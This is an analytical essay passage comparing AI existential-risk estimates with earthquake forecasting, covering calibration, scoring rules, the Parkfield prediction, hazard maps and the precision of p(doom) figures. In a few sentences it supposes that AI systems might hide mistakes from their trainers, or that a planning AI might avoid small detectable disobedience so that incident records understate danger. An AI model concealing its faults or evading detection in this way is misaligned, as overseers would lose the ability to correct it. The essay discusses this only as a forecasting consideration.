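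The essay is right about the simulation, but its reply assumes the point in dispute, that rival theories will keep predicting the same observations, and doesn't test this on any real pair of theories. Theories that disagree about how AI will turn out usually also disagree about something sooner, such as whether AI systems hide their mistakes from the people who train them, or whether companies fix dangerous faults before a release.

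The claim that news makes the camps disagree more also fits poorly with the rest of the argument. In the essay's own mathematics, a fully specified theory gives an observation the same probability whichever language the theory is written in. Anna and Ben must therefore shift their odds between the same two theories in the same direction. They can move in opposite directions only if they group theories differently or have never fully specified them. Most people who argue about AI haven't fully specified their theories, so the example of the security flaws is realistic, but they can make those theories less vague.

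The essayist also acknowledges that a dictionary of fixed length can translate any description from one language into another, so the lengths of the two descriptions can't differ by more than the length of the dictionary. Nobody knows how long that dictionary would be for the ways people actually talk about AI. If each theory's advantage were three bits instead of ten, Anna's estimate would be about 80% and Ben's about 11%.

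The essay proposes that rival camps agree in advance on an observable event that would have to come before a catastrophe, and on whether it should raise or lower their estimates. One suggested event is an AI system illicitly acquiring $100 million of computing resources on its own. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tried something similar with 22 people. The worried participants put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, much of the disagreement came from differences in worldview that go beyond AI, so a single test result is unlikely to remove it.

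Earthquake probabilities also depend partly on judgment. For Cascadia, reasonable choices gave estimates from 7.4% to 41%. But seismologists who disagree about whether the latest cluster of earthquakes has ended still agree on what would count as evidence. If the fault stays quiet for another two hundred years, they will all think it more likely that the cluster has ended. People who disagree about AI have very few agreements of that kind.

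### Small events and large ones

Seismologists use the Gutenberg–Richter law to estimate the rate of large earthquakes from small ones. In September 2026, a project began forecasting small and large AI disasters side by side. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard of forecasts by AI models. Four leading models each search the web, read sources and submit probabilities with their reasons, and the dashboard shows the median. The models repeat their forecasts every week, according to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026).

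AIRO covers harm from epidemics, cyberattacks and misaligned AI at rising levels of loss. A level can count deaths, illness or money, so one of them is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. At the top is a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the world's population. At launch, the models gave such a catastrophe, with AI as its immediate cause, a 0.47% chance by the end of 2030 and a 6% chance by the end of 2050. The individual models ranged from 1.5% to 7.5% for 2050. (Harford later reported less than 5%, perhaps from a newer run.)

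The models' estimates are much closer together than people's, but this may not mean much, because the models are trained on much the same text and could easily share a mistake. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares estimates from 241 models with those from 1,321 AI researchers. The middle 90% of the models' estimates ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, and the middle 90% of the researchers' ranged from 0% to 70%.

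Harford sees an advantage in AIRO's smaller losses, because we can observe them and might learn something from them about larger ones. We can learn about large earthquakes from small ones because the same process produces both. A rupture starts small and usually stops, but in a great earthquake it keeps going. It is much less clear that a chatbot's bad advice and the loss of control over a superintelligent system come from the same process.

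Experts don't seem to think so. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts about two sizes of disaster for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. For an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, the median was 2%. If we count only deaths, the second event is about 16 million times larger, but the expected number of such events is only about 48 times lower. If that drop were steady between the two sizes, each tenfold increase in deaths would make an event about 1.7 times rarer.

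California's earthquakes become rarer much faster, by a factor of about 4.6 for each tenfold increase in energy. Deaths and energy are different quantities, so there is no reason to expect the two slopes to match. But if AI disasters followed the earthquake slope, the 2% would fall to about 0.0015%. The experts presumably reached their 2% by imagining particular ways AI could kill hundreds of millions of people, rather than by extrapolating from smaller accidents. The two methods give answers that differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

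Even in computer security, which has far more incidents to study, researchers are still testing whether losses of every size follow one law. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026) finds it plausible that ordinary losses at single companies and losses of $100 billion or more follow the same power law, in which each tenfold increase in size makes an event rarer by a fixed factor. But testing this properly would require many more large losses than anyone has recorded. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, studies AI systems that jump suddenly from one kind of behaviour to another when some quantity passes a threshold. Such jumps can produce extreme losses, and Perrier warns that you can't automatically infer how the damage will vary from how a system's settings vary.

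AI differs from faults in two further ways. A system capable of planning might avoid small acts of disobedience that would give it away, so the record of small events would understate the danger. People also react to small disasters, which could make large ones less likely. Some of the institute's forecasters expected early incidents to lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. A counterpart of the Gutenberg–Richter law for AI would need evidence that neither effect matters much, and so far there is none.

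### A stable rate

The plates under California will move at almost the same speed in 2040 as they do today, so seismologists can apply old records to the coming decades. The earthquake rate still varies somewhat, as the lull around San Francisco after 1906 showed.

AI incidents from a few years ago are a much poorer guide to current risk. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of AI insurance, incidents per unit of use appear to be falling while the largest losses from a single incident appear to be rising. In 2022 a typical incident was an Air Canada chatbot inventing a refund policy. By 2026 a growing number of families were suing AI companies for wrongful death. An insurer relying on the 2022 record would have overestimated the rate of incidents and underestimated the size of the largest losses.

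AIRO's forecasts for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity assume that the rate will change. Dividing them into periods gives the following rough yearly risks:

| Period | Implied risk per year |
|---|---|
| First 12 months | 0.01% |
| From then to the end of 2030 | 0.14% |
| 2031 to 2050 | 0.29% |
| 2051 to 2100 | 0.14% |

If the first year's risk stayed constant, the total by 2050 would be about 0.24%, not 6%. Nearly all of the forecast therefore comes from an expectation about how AI will change, which the years so far without a catastrophe can't confirm. Earthquake forecasts also depend on expected changes in risk, but much less. Renewal models added about eight percentage points to the Bay Area's probability, a modest adjustment to a rate that seismologists had already estimated from the record of past earthquakes.

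### Independence from human choice

Forecasts and building codes won't affect when the Hayward fault breaks, although people do set off some earthquakes, for instance by pumping wastewater underground. But people can change how many die in an earthquake. P(doom) also depends on what people do, so it is more like the probability that an earthquake will kill a thousand people in Oakland, which depends on how many owners strengthen their buildings.

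A risk that depends on human choices can still be forecast. Terrorism is such a risk, and Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the US government has for years required insurers to put a price on hypothetical attacks. He wants the same done for severe AI risks. But forecasters have to say which choices they assume people will make.

Suppose you think AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe under present policy and a 4% chance if governments impose strict safety rules. If you think the rules are as likely as not, your overall p(doom) is

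0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 4% = 12%.

A colleague who agrees with you about both conditional figures but is 90% sure that governments will act has an overall p(doom) of 5.6%. The two of you would seem to disagree about AI, though you only disagree about how likely governments are to act. Neither total shows that the rules would reduce the risk by 16 points, which is the figure that matters most to a legislator.

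A low overall figure can also mislead people into doing nothing. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gave the example of an asteroid that we were certain to deflect. The probability of extinction would be close to zero, but cancelling the deflection for that reason would be absurd. For asteroids, we can avoid the confusion by asking what would happen if nobody acted. The reader doubted that anyone could do this for AI, because without human action there would be no AI, and because companies work on making AI controllable simply to sell it. He concluded that probabilities are useless here.

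That goes too far. Forecasters need only a clear description of the policy they are assuming, not a world without any safety work. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues gave 272 experts two such descriptions in late 2025. In one, companies and governments continue their existing practices and add no further protections against AI risks. In the other, they add pragmatic protections. The experts assessed 24 kinds of risk over five years, with a catastrophe defined as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Their average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the risks under existing practices, and still above 10% for five with the extra protections. These estimates are opinions, and the threshold is far below extinction, but comparing them shows a government how much experts expect the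 protections to reduce each risk, which a single p(doom) can't.

Even a conditional probability doesn't quite measure what a policy would achieve. Governments are more likely to impose strict rules after something has gone badly wrong, so scenarios with strict rules may also have the most dangerous AI. A forecaster could then assign those scenarios a higher risk while believing that the rules reduce it. To estimate the effect of the rules, a forecaster has to ask what would happen if governments adopted them now, with everything else as it is.

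A published estimate can also change the policy it depends on. If your 12% alarmed enough legislators to make the strict rules 90% likely, you would have to lower it to 5.6%. The institute's median expert already gives a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Hubinger attached no condition to his 10%, so his readers can't tell whether he assumed governments would act, perhaps because of warnings like his.

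## Whether the forecasts can be checked

No single outcome can show that a forecast of 72% was wrong, but people can check a forecaster's record over hundreds of forecasts. *Assessing how well earthquake hazard maps work* (Stein, Brooks and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from Kansas City, where the National Weather Service's rain forecasts were well calibrated, meaning that it rained on about 10% of the days given a 10% chance of rain, and likewise for other percentages. A local television station was less reliable and forecast rain more often than it fell.

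### Calibration and scoring

Suppose it rains on 6 days out of 20. One forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain every day. Another gives 50% on ten of the days, and it rains on five of them. On the other ten days she gives 10%, and it rains on one. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second forecaster is more useful for deciding whether to take an umbrella.

A scoring rule can measure the difference by multiplying together the probabilities that a forecaster gave to what actually happened on each of the twenty days. If the forecast was a 30% chance of rain and the day was dry, the probability used is 70%. The product is about 1 in 202,000 for the first forecaster and 1 in 26,400 for the second, so the observed weather was about 7.7 times as probable under the second forecaster's probabilities.

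Because such products soon become tiny, statisticians usually add up logarithms instead and call the result a log score. This score rewards forecasters for stating the probability they actually believe. Zhuang and Sornette (2026) show in *How to quantify earthquake predictability?* that, for a coin that lands heads a quarter of the time, a forecaster gets the best expected score by saying 25%. Someone who says 50% scores an average of 0.131 lower per toss. Odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the better forecaster correspond to a score difference of about 3.0 (the natural logarithm of 20), which takes about 23 tosses, on average, to accumulate.

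### The Parkfield forecast

Parkfield is a village on the San Andreas fault in central California. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck there in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, an average of 22 years apart. The last three produced very similar seismograms, and in both 1934 and 1966 a magnitude 5.1 foreshock came 17 minutes before the main earthquake. Bakun and Lindh (1985), in *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment*, concluded that the same stretch of fault kept breaking in the same way. They forecast the next earthquake for the start of 1988, with a 95% range of 5.2 years on either side.

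The range was so narrow because of how Bakun and Lindh treated the 1934 earthquake. It came a decade early and the next one came 32 years later, but the 44 years from 1922 to 1966 equal two normal intervals. They proposed that the fault breaks when stress reaches a fixed limit, and that a foreshock or something similar occasionally sets it off early, so in their model an earthquake can be early but never late. They left out 1934 and fitted a straight line to the other five dates, which lay close to it. Using all the intervals would still have put the next earthquake in 1988, but the intervals have a standard deviation of about seven years, which on a bell curve gives a 95% range of about fourteen years on either side.

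One of the paper's endnotes gives two much lower probabilities of the earthquake by the spring of 1993, 67% from another method and 31% from the Poisson formula. According to the same note, the 95% range has "extremely limited" significance because it rests on so few earthquakes.

According to *Earthquake prediction lessons from Parkfield Experiment* (Michael and Langbein, 1993), a federal panel endorsed the Parkfield forecast, the first earthquake prediction it had approved. USGS and the state of California each contributed $1 million for instruments, including a laser that could detect a change of about a millimetre over several kilometres. Scientists also set up a system of alerts. In October 1992 a small earthquake triggered the highest level, which meant a 37% chance of the expected earthquake within 72 hours. The expected earthquake did not occur in that period, or after a second top-level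 alert in November 1993. These two misses are not surprising, since with a 37% chance each time, both alerts would fail about 40% of the time.

The forecast expired with no earthquake. It had given that outcome a 5% chance, while the Poisson figure of 31% left a 69% chance, so under the scoring rule the quiet years favoured the Poisson figure by about 14 to 1. This suggests that 95% was too high, although it is possible that the 5% chance simply occurred, which is how LibreTexts' textbook account, *Forecasts Instead of Predictions (The Parkfield Experiment)*, treats the result. A single event can seriously test a forecast if the forecaster is confident enough and sets a short enough deadline.

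The official review, USGS's *Earthquake Research at Parkfield, California, for 1993 and Beyond*, concluded that the model was too simple. By then, measurements had shown that the 1934 and 1966 earthquakes moved the ground by different amounts, so they were not exact repeats. The reviewers thought Bakun and Lindh should have allowed for the chance that their assumptions were wrong, which would have widened the forecast window. Most newer estimates put the chance of the earthquake at about 10% a year.

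The Parkfield earthquake came on 28 September 2004, with a magnitude of 6.0. The revised estimate of 10% a year, counted from the start of 1993, gave about a 29% chance of waiting that long, so it held up well. The earthquake broke the expected stretch of fault and was about the expected size. But the California Integrated Seismic Network's *Comparison with the forecast* notes that it had no foreshocks and that the rupture ran northwest, whereas the previous three had run southeast. Harris and Arrowsmith (2006), in *Introduction to the Special Issue on the 2004 Parkfield Earthquake*, call it the best-recorded earthquake in the world to that date, yet the instruments seem to have detected nothing unusual beforehand. The fault had also accumulated enough strain to repeat the slip of the 1966 earthquake long before 2004, so it does not simply break again as soon as it has built up that much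 strain.

In *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, Jackson and Kagan (2006) don't accept the 2004 earthquake even as a late success, because an earthquake matching the forecast's general description was reasonably likely to happen by chance. They also complain that later versions of the model have more adjustable parameters, which makes them harder to refute. CISN points out that the earthquake was not late by the methods in official use by 2004, which allow for irregular intervals.

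Allowing for irregularity is surely an improvement, because Parkfield's intervals are irregular. But a model consistent with an earthquake in either 1988 or 2004 is harder to test than one that ruled out 2004. The renewal models that raise the Bay Area's probability from about 64% to 72% are also hard to test. They assume a looser version of the same build-up and release of strain, and each of the region's large faults breaks too rarely for anyone to have observed several cycles.

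In *Implications for prediction and hazard assessment from the 2004 Parkfield earthquake*, Bakun, Aagaard and colleagues (2005) recommended concentrating on better forecasts of where damaging shaking will occur and how strong it will be.

### Surprises on the hazard map

Seismologists publish forecasts of shaking as hazard maps, which inform building codes. A typical map shows the level of shaking that each place has a 10% chance of exceeding within fifty years.

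In 2011 the seismologist Robert Geller compared Japan's national hazard map with the earthquakes since 1979 that had killed ten or more people. All of them, including that year's magnitude 9.1 Tohoku earthquake, struck areas the map showed as low hazard. Stein and colleagues mention similar mismatches for the 2008 Wenchuan earthquake in China and the 2010 Haiti earthquake.

Defenders of the maps can reply that some towns would shake harder than even a perfect map showed. If every site has a 10% chance of exceeding the mapped level in fifty years, about a tenth of the sites should do so, and a map with no such sites would have overstated the danger. Stein and colleagues tested this with simulated earthquakes in an imaginary region the size of Belgium, where they knew the true hazard exactly. After fifty simulated years, about the expected number of places had shaken harder than the mapped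 level.

The reply can account for a few surprises, but it is weaker when every deadly earthquake in three decades falls in a low-hazard area. Still, Geller's list is not a fair sample of shaking, because it includes only earthquakes that killed people, and deaths also depend on how buildings are constructed and, at Tohoku, on the tsunami. A fair test must also include places that had no strong shaking.

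Stein and colleagues describe two tests of that kind. In both, the maps had overstated the shaking, the opposite of what one would expect from the list of disasters. They compared a map of Italy with records of shaking from 217 BC to AD 2002 and found that the recorded shaking was generally much weaker than the map implied, although the old records may have missed earthquakes or understated them. They also used a 510-year record from Japan to compare the national map with a uniform one that assigned the same hazard everywhere. The national map was better at showing where the shaking would be stronger, but the uniform map was better at forecasting what share of sites would exceed the mapped level.

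The Japanese map improved when the researchers averaged it over distances of up to about 100 kilometres. It evidently contained real information about which regions are more dangerous but may have been more detailed than the evidence justified.

### Forecasts fixed in advance

These comparisons use past earthquakes, and people who already know where those struck can unintentionally fit a map to them. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Geophysical Insights for Earthquake Forecasting* (2025) describes two ways to guard against this. In a pseudo-prospective test, modellers use data only up to some past date and forecast the earthquakes that followed. In a prospective test, they submit their forecasts before the earthquakes happen, so they can't have fitted the forecasts to the results.

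Large-scale prospective testing began in California. A working group that formed in 2001 invited rival forecasts instead of trying to agree on one, according to *Assessment of Point Process Models for Earthquake Forecasting* (2013). Entrants forecast California's earthquakes from 2006 to 2011 using only earlier data. The contest grew into the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability, an independent body that stores the forecasts, supplies the earthquake data and publishes the scoring rules.

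The Collaboratory has run tests for California, Japan, New Zealand, Italy, parts of the Pacific and the whole globe. *Residual analysis methods for space–time point processes* (2012) explains that forecasters divide a region into small cells, a tenth of a degree on each side in the one-day forecasts, and state how many earthquakes they expect in each cell for each 0.1 step in magnitude. For Italy, forecasters submitted eighteen five-year and ten-year forecasts to a testing centre in Zurich for an experiment that began on 1 August 2009. *Retrospective Evaluation of the Five-Year and Ten-Year CSEP-Italy Earthquake Forecasts* (Zechar, Marzocchi and Wiemer, 2010) compared twelve of them with past earthquakes while the real test was beginning.

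The five-year Californian test counted earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or greater. At UCERF3's average rates, California and its surroundings have about 40 earthquakes of magnitude 5 or greater in five years, but fewer than one of magnitude 6.7 or greater. A few years are therefore enough to compare forecasts of moderate earthquakes, but not of earthquakes large enough to destroy cities.

In a review of what seismologists had established by 2026, Zhuang and Sornette find that most of the predictability in when and where earthquakes happen comes from clustering, because one earthquake often triggers others, and from some places being persistently more active than others. A model that raises its forecast after each earthquake and lowers it as the aftershocks die away can therefore do better than one that assumes a constant rate. In the standard model of this type, however, the size of the next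 earthquake does not depend on what came before. The improvement is mainly in forecasting aftershocks, so it is little evidence about whether the Hayward fault is more dangerous because it has not broken since 1868.

Even for clusters, the scoring has gaps. *Design and Implementation of a 25-Yr Pseudoprospective Earthquake Forecasting Experiment in China* (2025) warns that most evaluation methods do not explicitly account for extremes, such as periods with far more earthquakes than usual.

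The official thirty-year forecasts can be checked against a longer record of large earthquakes. *Exceedance Probabilities for Large Earthquakes From DIY Local Earthquake Ensemble Nowcasting* (2026) points out that UCERF2's forecast from 2007, which gave the Bay Area a 63% chance of a magnitude 6.7 earthquake, is past its midpoint. No such earthquake has happened, but if the rate is constant, the forecast implied about a 53% chance of getting this far without one. Under the 70% forecast from 1999, the chance of 27 years without such an earthquake was about 34%. Those 27 years favour a 35% forecast over the 70% one by only 2 to 1.

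The same paper validates its new forecast by showing that the probabilities are close to the official ones. The comparison is useful, but two forecasts can agree and both be wrong, especially when both draw on California's past earthquakes.

### Why rare events resist testing

Testing becomes much harder as probabilities get smaller. Suppose two people forecast a series of independent disasters, and one always says 1% while the other always says 0.1%. Each time nothing happens, the evidence favours the lower forecast by 0.999 to 0.99, or about 1.009 to 1. The number of quiet questions needed to reach 20 to 1 is

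n = ln 20 / ln(0.999/0.99) ≈ 331.

With the biased coin, 23 tosses were enough on average. Even 331 questions might not show which forecaster is right. If the true probability is 0.1%, the chance that at least one of the disasters happens is still 28%. A single disaster would favour the 1% forecaster by 10 to 1, and it would take about 250 more questions without a disaster to cancel that evidence.

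Extinction forecasts can't be checked against anything like 331 questions. Suppose Hubinger had said exactly 10% for the decade to September 2036 and someone else had said 0.1%. Survival would be 1.11 times as likely under the lower forecast as under the higher one (0.999 against 0.9). If humanity survived, a reader who had thought the two forecasts equally credible would raise the lower one's probability from 50% to about 53%. If both forecasters repeated their figures every decade, it would take nearly 290 years of survival for the ratio to reach 20 to 1. Survival to 2100 would favour the tournament's superforecasters over its AI experts by only 1.03 to 1.

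Extinction would favour a p(doom) of 10% over one of 0.1% by 100 to 1, but nobody would be left to record it. The Cosmos Institute essayist was therefore right that events will never embarrass someone who said 10%. Events won't do much to support the 0.1% forecast either, so a sceptic can't count each quiet year as a successful forecast.

### Forecasts of AI progress

We can check the same people's forecasts on questions with earlier answers. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions from the 2022 tournament had been resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had expected too little progress in AI. These are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

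| Result | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These four questions are far from independent, since anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI would have missed all four. Multiplying the columns, which would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, therefore overstates the evidence. Its true weight is somewhere between that of one question and that of four.

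The experts did not keep this advantage on other questions. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the domain experts more than the superforecasters. The experts' median forecast was that machines would be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024. The superforecasters' median was 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Individual forecasters in both groups were also no more accurate than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the existing trend.

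In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored a more recent set of forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd (2026) found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated the previous 18 months of AI progress the most. AI researchers had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. In August 2025 Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

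The largest forecasting error was in research mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than a thousand AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem of the kind that carries a Millennium Prize in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved such a problem. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of doing so by the end of 2027.

Todd's survey is informal, and many of his measures rise together when AI improves. Other forecasters did better on some of the same benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, almost exactly right. The same respondents expected 62% on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, but the result was 82%. Forecasters often underestimated how quickly AI's abilities would improve, but Todd notes that most correctly expected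 no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

Overconfidence is different from being wrong about the pace, and it can show up before anyone knows the answer. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked people for 90% ranges on AI's abilities in 2027, including how AI would rank in a programming contest. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, he reports that the ranges for the contest were so narrow and scattered that at most half could contain the result, whatever it turned out to be. Anyone could have been sure of being right by answering "between 0 and 100%". Carlini saw the same overconfidence on every question.

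### From AI progress to extinction

A good record of forecasting AI progress is relevant to only part of p(doom). It is relevant to claims like Carlsmith's first premise, that people will build very capable AI. But we can't use a mathematics benchmark to determine whether his third premise, about how hard it is to build AI that doesn't seek power, deserves 40% or 4%. The lower figure would cut his total from about 5% to about 0.5%.

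The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between tournament participants' accuracy on near-term questions and their estimates of the various long-term existential risks. This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because the 38 near-term questions ranged from nuclear weapons to renewable energy, many concerned things that change slowly, and the people most and least worried about AI gave similar answers to many short-range questions. A test with more questions about AI might show a connection.

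More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. A yes would favour the experts' forecast by 9 to 1, while a no would favour the superforecasters' by only about 1.09 to 1. Either result would be evidence about when AGI arrives, but not about how dangerous it is.

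P(doom) also depends on how governments, companies and the public respond, and people who forecast AI well have a poorer record on those subjects. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 essay by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo correctly predicted chatbots, then models that write out their reasoning, then AI agents. He also predicted a great surge of AI propaganda and an internet divided into separate ideological networks, but neither happened as he described. Similarly, AI's abilities have grown at close to the pace he described in his later scenario, *AI 2027*, but he also predicted that China would bring its AI labs together by mid-2026, and they still compete with one another. Nardo argues that extending trend lines works for AI's abilities but not for politics, which will increasingly determine how AI turns out.

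AI forecasters may let researchers measure how quickly forecasting skill declines as subjects become less familiar. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, and that the next task is to learn how this success declines on less ordinary ones. An AI can answer thousands of questions at little cost, so researchers could collect forecasts of 331 rare events far more easily than with a panel of people. They could then see how the AI's accuracy changes as deadlines lengthen and precedents become scarce. To apply the result to extinction, they would have to extrapolate beyond every question that anyone had been able to score.

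## How many digits an estimate can carry

Nobody can score a p(doom), so a forecaster can add two decimal places to one without being shown wrong. In August 2026 the blogger Liam Robins published a p(doom) of 17.42%. A month later Hubinger wrote only ">10%". Robins's figure is more precise, meaning more finely stated, but that doesn't make it more accurate, meaning closer to the truth. For example, "312.47 kilometres" is a more precise answer than "between 500 and 600 kilometres" for the distance from San Francisco to Los Angeles, but only the second is correct. We can look up the distance between two cities, but not the true risk from AI, so only the forecaster's method can justify the digits.

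### Percentage points and odds

How much one percentage point matters depends on where it falls on the scale, and odds show this better than percentages do. Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't, so a probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99.

| Change | Odds before | Odds after | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 51% | 1 to 1 | 1.04 to 1 | 1.04 |
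| 10% to 11% | 1 to 9 | 1 to 8.1 | 1.11 |
| 1% to 2% | 1 to 99 | 1 to 49 | 2.02 |
| 0.1% to 1.1% | 1 to 999 | 1 to 90 | 11.1 |

Bayes' rule also works on odds. It multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Moving an estimate from 50% to 51% takes a ratio of only 1.04, and almost any piece of news is that strong as evidence. Moving it from 1% to 2% takes a ratio of about 2.

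The number of decimal places is therefore a poor guide to precision. Going from 17.42% to 17.43% changes the odds by less than one part in a thousand, but going from 0.01% to 0.02% doubles them. The same thing happens near 100%. Scribner gives the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's p(doom) as 99.99%, while TweakTown's *AI safety expert predicts a 99.999999% chance of p(doom)* gives it as 99.999999%. The two figures differ by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, but the first leaves humanity a 1 in 10,000 chance of avoiding doom and the second a 1 in 100 million chance.

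For some purposes, a one-point change in probability matters equally at any starting level. For example, cutting the risk of extinction from 51% to 50% saves the same expected number of lives as cutting it from 2% to 1%.

### What forecasters lose by rounding

Vague words for probability can mislead people. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately thought that a group of Cuban exiles had about a 30% chance of overthrowing Fidel Castro. They told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean the odds were good. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) begins with this case and then measures how much accuracy forecasters lose when they give up exact numbers.

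Friedman and colleagues used data from a geopolitical forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The data cover 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date. They gave each forecast a Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. A forecast of 60%, for example, scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't.

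They then rounded every forecast to the middle of a wider band and scored it again. Using two bands imitates an analyst who writes only "we judge that". Three bands imitate low, moderate and high confidence, and seven imitate a scale of words such as "unlikely" and "very likely". On the median question, rounding made the scores worse by these amounts:

| Forecasters | Seven equal bands | Three bands | Two bands |
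|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1.2% | 7.3% | 22.1% |
| Untrained people working alone | 0.2% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Trained people working in teams | 2.4% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| Superforecasters | 10.2% | 54.7% | 141.7% |

The superforecasters' losses from rounding look large partly because their errors were small to begin with. If a superforecaster says 2% and the event doesn't happen, her score is 0.0004. Rounding her forecast to about 7%, the middle of the lowest of seven bands, makes her score nearly thirteen times worse, though 7% would still have been a good forecast.

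The results give good reason to use numbers instead of words, but they do little to justify decimal places. Friedman and colleagues also rounded the forecasts into equal bands and looked for the smallest number of bands that did not detectably reduce accuracy. The average superforecaster needed about eleven, each roughly nine percentage points wide. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence analysis, doubted that an analyst who says 70% instead of 60% is expressing anything more than a stronger feeling. The best forecasters can apparently tell those two apart, but nothing in the study suggests that they can tell 61% from 62%, and the participants rarely tried. About half of all forecasts were multiples of ten, and another quarter were multiples of five.

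Equal bands are also a crude test at the low end of the scale, where most p(doom) estimates lie. The lowest of the seven bands runs from 0% to 14%, so rounding would turn Hubinger's 10%, the tournament experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% into the same 7%. Friedman and colleagues found that, within that band, rounding made the superforecasters' median score 32% worse, so their distinctions between small probabilities were informative. For forecasters as a whole, rounding made the average score in that band slightly worse and the median score slightly better. The difference between a p(doom) of 0.4% and one of 4% may therefore be informative if the forecaster has a superforecaster's skill, and may mean very little otherwise.

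Even for superforecasters, the evidence comes from short-range questions. Participants made the average forecast 76 days before the question closed, and Hubinger's decade is about 48 times as long. Friedman and colleagues warn that their data can't describe forecasts several years ahead. Rounding reduced accuracy about as much on the longer questions as on the shorter ones, which is mildly encouraging, but all of them closed while the study was running. The organisers also chose questions with clear answers, and participants could learn from their results, whereas no one estimating the risk of extinction has ever had a result to learn from.

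### How 2.76% became 17.42%

*My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2025) shows all its working, so readers can trace where its digits come from. Robins started from eleven claims that the podcast host Liron Shapira had collected as possible reasons to reject AI doom. He gave a 15% chance to the claim that AGI isn't coming soon, 30% to the claim that intelligence yields moral goodness, and 1% to the claim that a misaligned superintelligence would spare us. He merged two of the claims and gave no number to the last, which concerns whether such forecasts make sense. He then used a flowchart to combine the nine probabilities into a 30.63% chance of doom by 2040.

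He then multiplied this by three factors. The first was 0.75, because earlier prophecies of doom had failed. The second was 0.2, because superforecasters expected humanity to be fine, and the third was 0.6, because AI developers and senior officials didn't seem alarmed:

30.63% × 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 2.76%

The arithmetic is right to two decimal places, but the method has a mistake that changes the first digit. Robins called his multipliers Bayes factors but applied them to probabilities, and Bayes factors multiply odds. Applied to the odds, they would have given 3.8%. A reader of the post noticed that the method also could never produce an answer above 9%, even for someone who began certain of doom, because the three factors multiply to 0.09.

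The factors were guesses, and they cut the estimate by more than 90%. Robins already thought his p(doom) was between 1% and 5% before he started, and he acknowledged that readers should be suspicious of a calculation that lands in the middle of its author's earlier range. In a debate on Shapira's podcast that July, he gave his 95% error bars as roughly 0.1% to 80% or 90%. By the end, he had weakened the three factors to 0.8, 0.4 and 0.7, which raised his p(doom) to about 8%, although his gut feeling was still about 5%.

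In *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, Shapira pointed out that a move from 3% to 8% is much bigger than it sounds, because the odds against doom fall from about 32 to 1 to about 12 to 1. But he overstated its size when he compared it to a move from 50% to more than 90%. The same proportional change in odds would raise 50% to about 74%.

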